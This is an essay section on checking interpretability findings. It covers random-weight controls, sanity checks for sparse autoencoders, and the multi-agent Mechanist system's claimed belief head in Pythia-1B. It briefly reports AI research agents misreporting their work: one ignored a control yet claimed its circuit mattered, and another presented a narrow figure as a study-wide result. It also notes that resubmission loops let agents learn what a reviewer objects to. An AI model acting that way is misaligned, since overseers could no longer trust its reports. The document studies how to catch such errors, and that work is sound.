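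Some findings hold up when trained layers are compared with random ones. When the researchers tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are in the world, much of the information was already in the vectors for the words, before the first layer. Random layers lost some of it, while the trained layers slightly improved on it, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The model learns something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

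Features from sparse autoencoders have done worse. Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores barely distinguished a large trained network from a random one. They also ran a harsher control, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores then dropped to about chance, as expected if the random network had scored well because it treated each word consistently.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. A language model given descriptions of these features could predict when they were active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing. The randomised autoencoders' features included "time-related expressions indicating future events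 and deadlines" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", neither of which would look suspicious to a reader.

"Close" overstates it, however, because the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles, that leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score on a test of editing facts through the features fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. The study shows that a high score is weak evidence for a set of features, but it doesn't show that training the directions is useless.

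Experiments that intervene on a network still need controls. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers train a map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then swap in the value of one variable from another prompt and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Language models with random weights cannot do the task about Mary and John, yet with a sufficiently flexible map they passed this test on it 100% of the time, because the map supplied the algorithm. Restricting the map, for instance to linear functions, avoids this problem, and patching a whole attention head requires no trained map.

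A good method can pass such a control with few false positives. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 features in three models with random weights. It found none in two of them and 11 in the third. A broader search of the third model, without a list of concepts to look for, found one more supposed feature, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", words with no obvious concept in common.

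### Who interprets the result

An interpretability agent that explains its own experiments is judging its own work, as the A-Lab's software did. Wang and colleagues instead divided the work in Mechanist, the system that found a "belief" head in Pythia-1B, among four agents, one each for hypothesis, experiment, verification and revision. The agents pass files to one another but don't share a conversation. The verification agent checks that the data and metrics are sound and that every reported number comes from a completed run. If the results support a conclusion, it tests whether the conclusion holds with a different method, dataset or model. GPT-5.4 acts as an outside reviewer.

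This is better than letting one agent do everything, since the verification agent hasn't seen the reasoning that led to the hypothesis and is less likely to defend it. But in the published case studies, all four agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of alternative explanation, it will probably overlook it in both roles. GPT-5.4 comes from another company and should help more, though language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

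The order of the steps further weakens the outside review. In the published description, the process ends once a result satisfies the verification agent, so GPT-5.4 reviews only the results that did not. An outside reviewer would be more useful for checking the results that passed. The A-Lab also stopped work on a target at the first apparent success.

Revision creates another problem. Mechanist revises a rejected finding and submits it again until it passes or the budget runs out. Suppose the verification agent passes 10% of wrong findings, and a wrong finding stays wrong through five attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of slipping through, the chance that one of them does is

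1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Real corrections would lower this figure, but an agent that learns what the reviewer objects to could raise it. A simple safeguard would be a final reviewer who sees each finding only once and is told how many earlier attempts there were.

Wang and colleagues also tested Mechanist on 16 published interpretability papers. Mechanist received only each paper's claim and had to design experiments to check that claim. Three human experts and two language models graded the work, and all five ranked Mechanist above Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist. The human experts saw larger differences between the systems than the language models did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts notice subtle mistakes in method that language models miss, which is a reason to keep some human reviewers.

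### Checking the belief head

Mechanist claims that head 4.1 lets Pythia-1B report what another person believes. In one example of the task, the prompt says that James believes malaria is treated with antibiotics, and the model has to say either what James thinks or what is true.

Head 4.1 might instead just copy answers from the prompt, whether or not they are anyone's beliefs. The answer to the question about James is in the prompt, whereas the true answer has to come from what the model learned in training. We could run five checks on the claim, and we will consider this alternative explanation under each one.

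First, the agent records a prediction where it can't later edit it. It might predict that zeroing head 4.1 will lower accuracy on questions about beliefs by at least 30 percentage points on new prompts. This guards against choosing a head that scored well by chance. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, so if none of them had anything to do with beliefs, a test with a 5% threshold would still pick out about six. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary estimates mislead when a method scans many candidates and refines its hypotheses as it goes. The copying explanation also predicts the drop in accuracy, so the agent should add a prediction on which the two explanations differ. For example, on "Anna's drink is tea. What is Anna's drink?", zeroing the head should barely affect accuracy if the head handles only beliefs, but should lower it sharply if the head copies answers.

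Mechanist then zeroed head 4.1, and accuracy on the belief questions fell by more than half. This would not have happened if the head contained the information but the model didn't use it. Zeroing three other heads raised accuracy on belief questions to 1.00 and lowered accuracy on questions about the truth from 0.78 to 0.21. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of question. But the same pattern would appear if the three heads recalled facts and head 4.1 copied from the prompt.

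Activation patching would be a better test than zeroing. Patching in the head's output from a prompt in which James believes something else should change the answer to match that belief.

An intervention can also miss a component that matters, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two parts of a network each copy the same input, 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either part does. Removing one part doesn't change the output. An experimenter can detect both parts by forcing each one to 1 while the input is 0, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could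 reproduce the same behaviour.

The third check is a control. A network with random weights would be of little use here because it can't answer the questions. Mechanist instead zeroed randomly chosen heads, and accuracy hardly changed, so the effect of zeroing head 4.1 doesn't come from removing just any head. Random heads may be too easy a comparison, though, because many heads do very little. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each feature with ten others that are about as active but unrelated to the concept. Head 4.1 could similarly be compared with heads whose outputs are about as large.

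Researchers usually compare a circuit with a random set of components of the same size. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over ten such sets, and *MechRL* (2026) uses a random set of connections to check circuits that agents have found. One of the agents in Bai and colleagues' study ran this control but ignored the result. Removing its circuit for unanswerable questions did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, but the agent claimed that the circuit was important. Beating a random set is also an easy test to pass, since Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness can rank the worse of two plausible circuits first.

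None of these comparisons distinguishes tracking beliefs from copying, because an ordinary head would do neither. Changing the question, as with the one about Anna's tea, does distinguish them.

Fourth, another research group or, failing that, an agent built on another company's model should repeat the experiment. It receives the plan, the code and the written prediction, but not the results, and it writes its own prompts. This would expose a score based on the first 20 examples, a bug in the analysis, or an effect that depends on particular wording. Dependence on wording is common. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuit-finding methods can return substantially different circuits when researchers replace the examples with equivalent ones.

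Wang and colleagues report finding belief heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another family of language models. The result is therefore probably not an accident of one network, but the same system did the work in every case. If another group reruns the work with a plan that contains only questions about beliefs and facts, it will get the same numbers and will again fail to rule out the copying explanation. Similarly, experts who repeated the A-Lab's scans would have got the same X-ray patterns.

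Finally, a person reads the claim and asks whether the evidence supports all of it. A reader who knows the field may well ask how anyone can tell a belief from any other statement in the prompt, and send the claim back for that test. Human readers also notice when the text misdescribes a number. In Bai and colleagues' study of how models handle instructions in several languages, a person noticed that an agent had presented a figure of +0.13 for one neuron as a result for the whole study, when it came from a translation task alone.

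People can read only some of the findings. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, 100 of which are wrong, and an expert reads 50. At 2.2 hours each, this takes 110 hours. An expert who recognises every error will almost certainly find at least one. But reviewers in controlled trials caught at most about a third of planted errors, and at that rate the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.1 × 1/3)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%.

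Even when the reading goes well, the expert typically catches one or two of the 100 wrong findings, so the reading is more useful for checking the agent than for removing individual errors. If the expert discovers that the agent mistook copying for belief in one finding, someone should look for the same mistake in the 950 findings that nobody has read. Software can apply the question about Anna's tea to all the similar ones.
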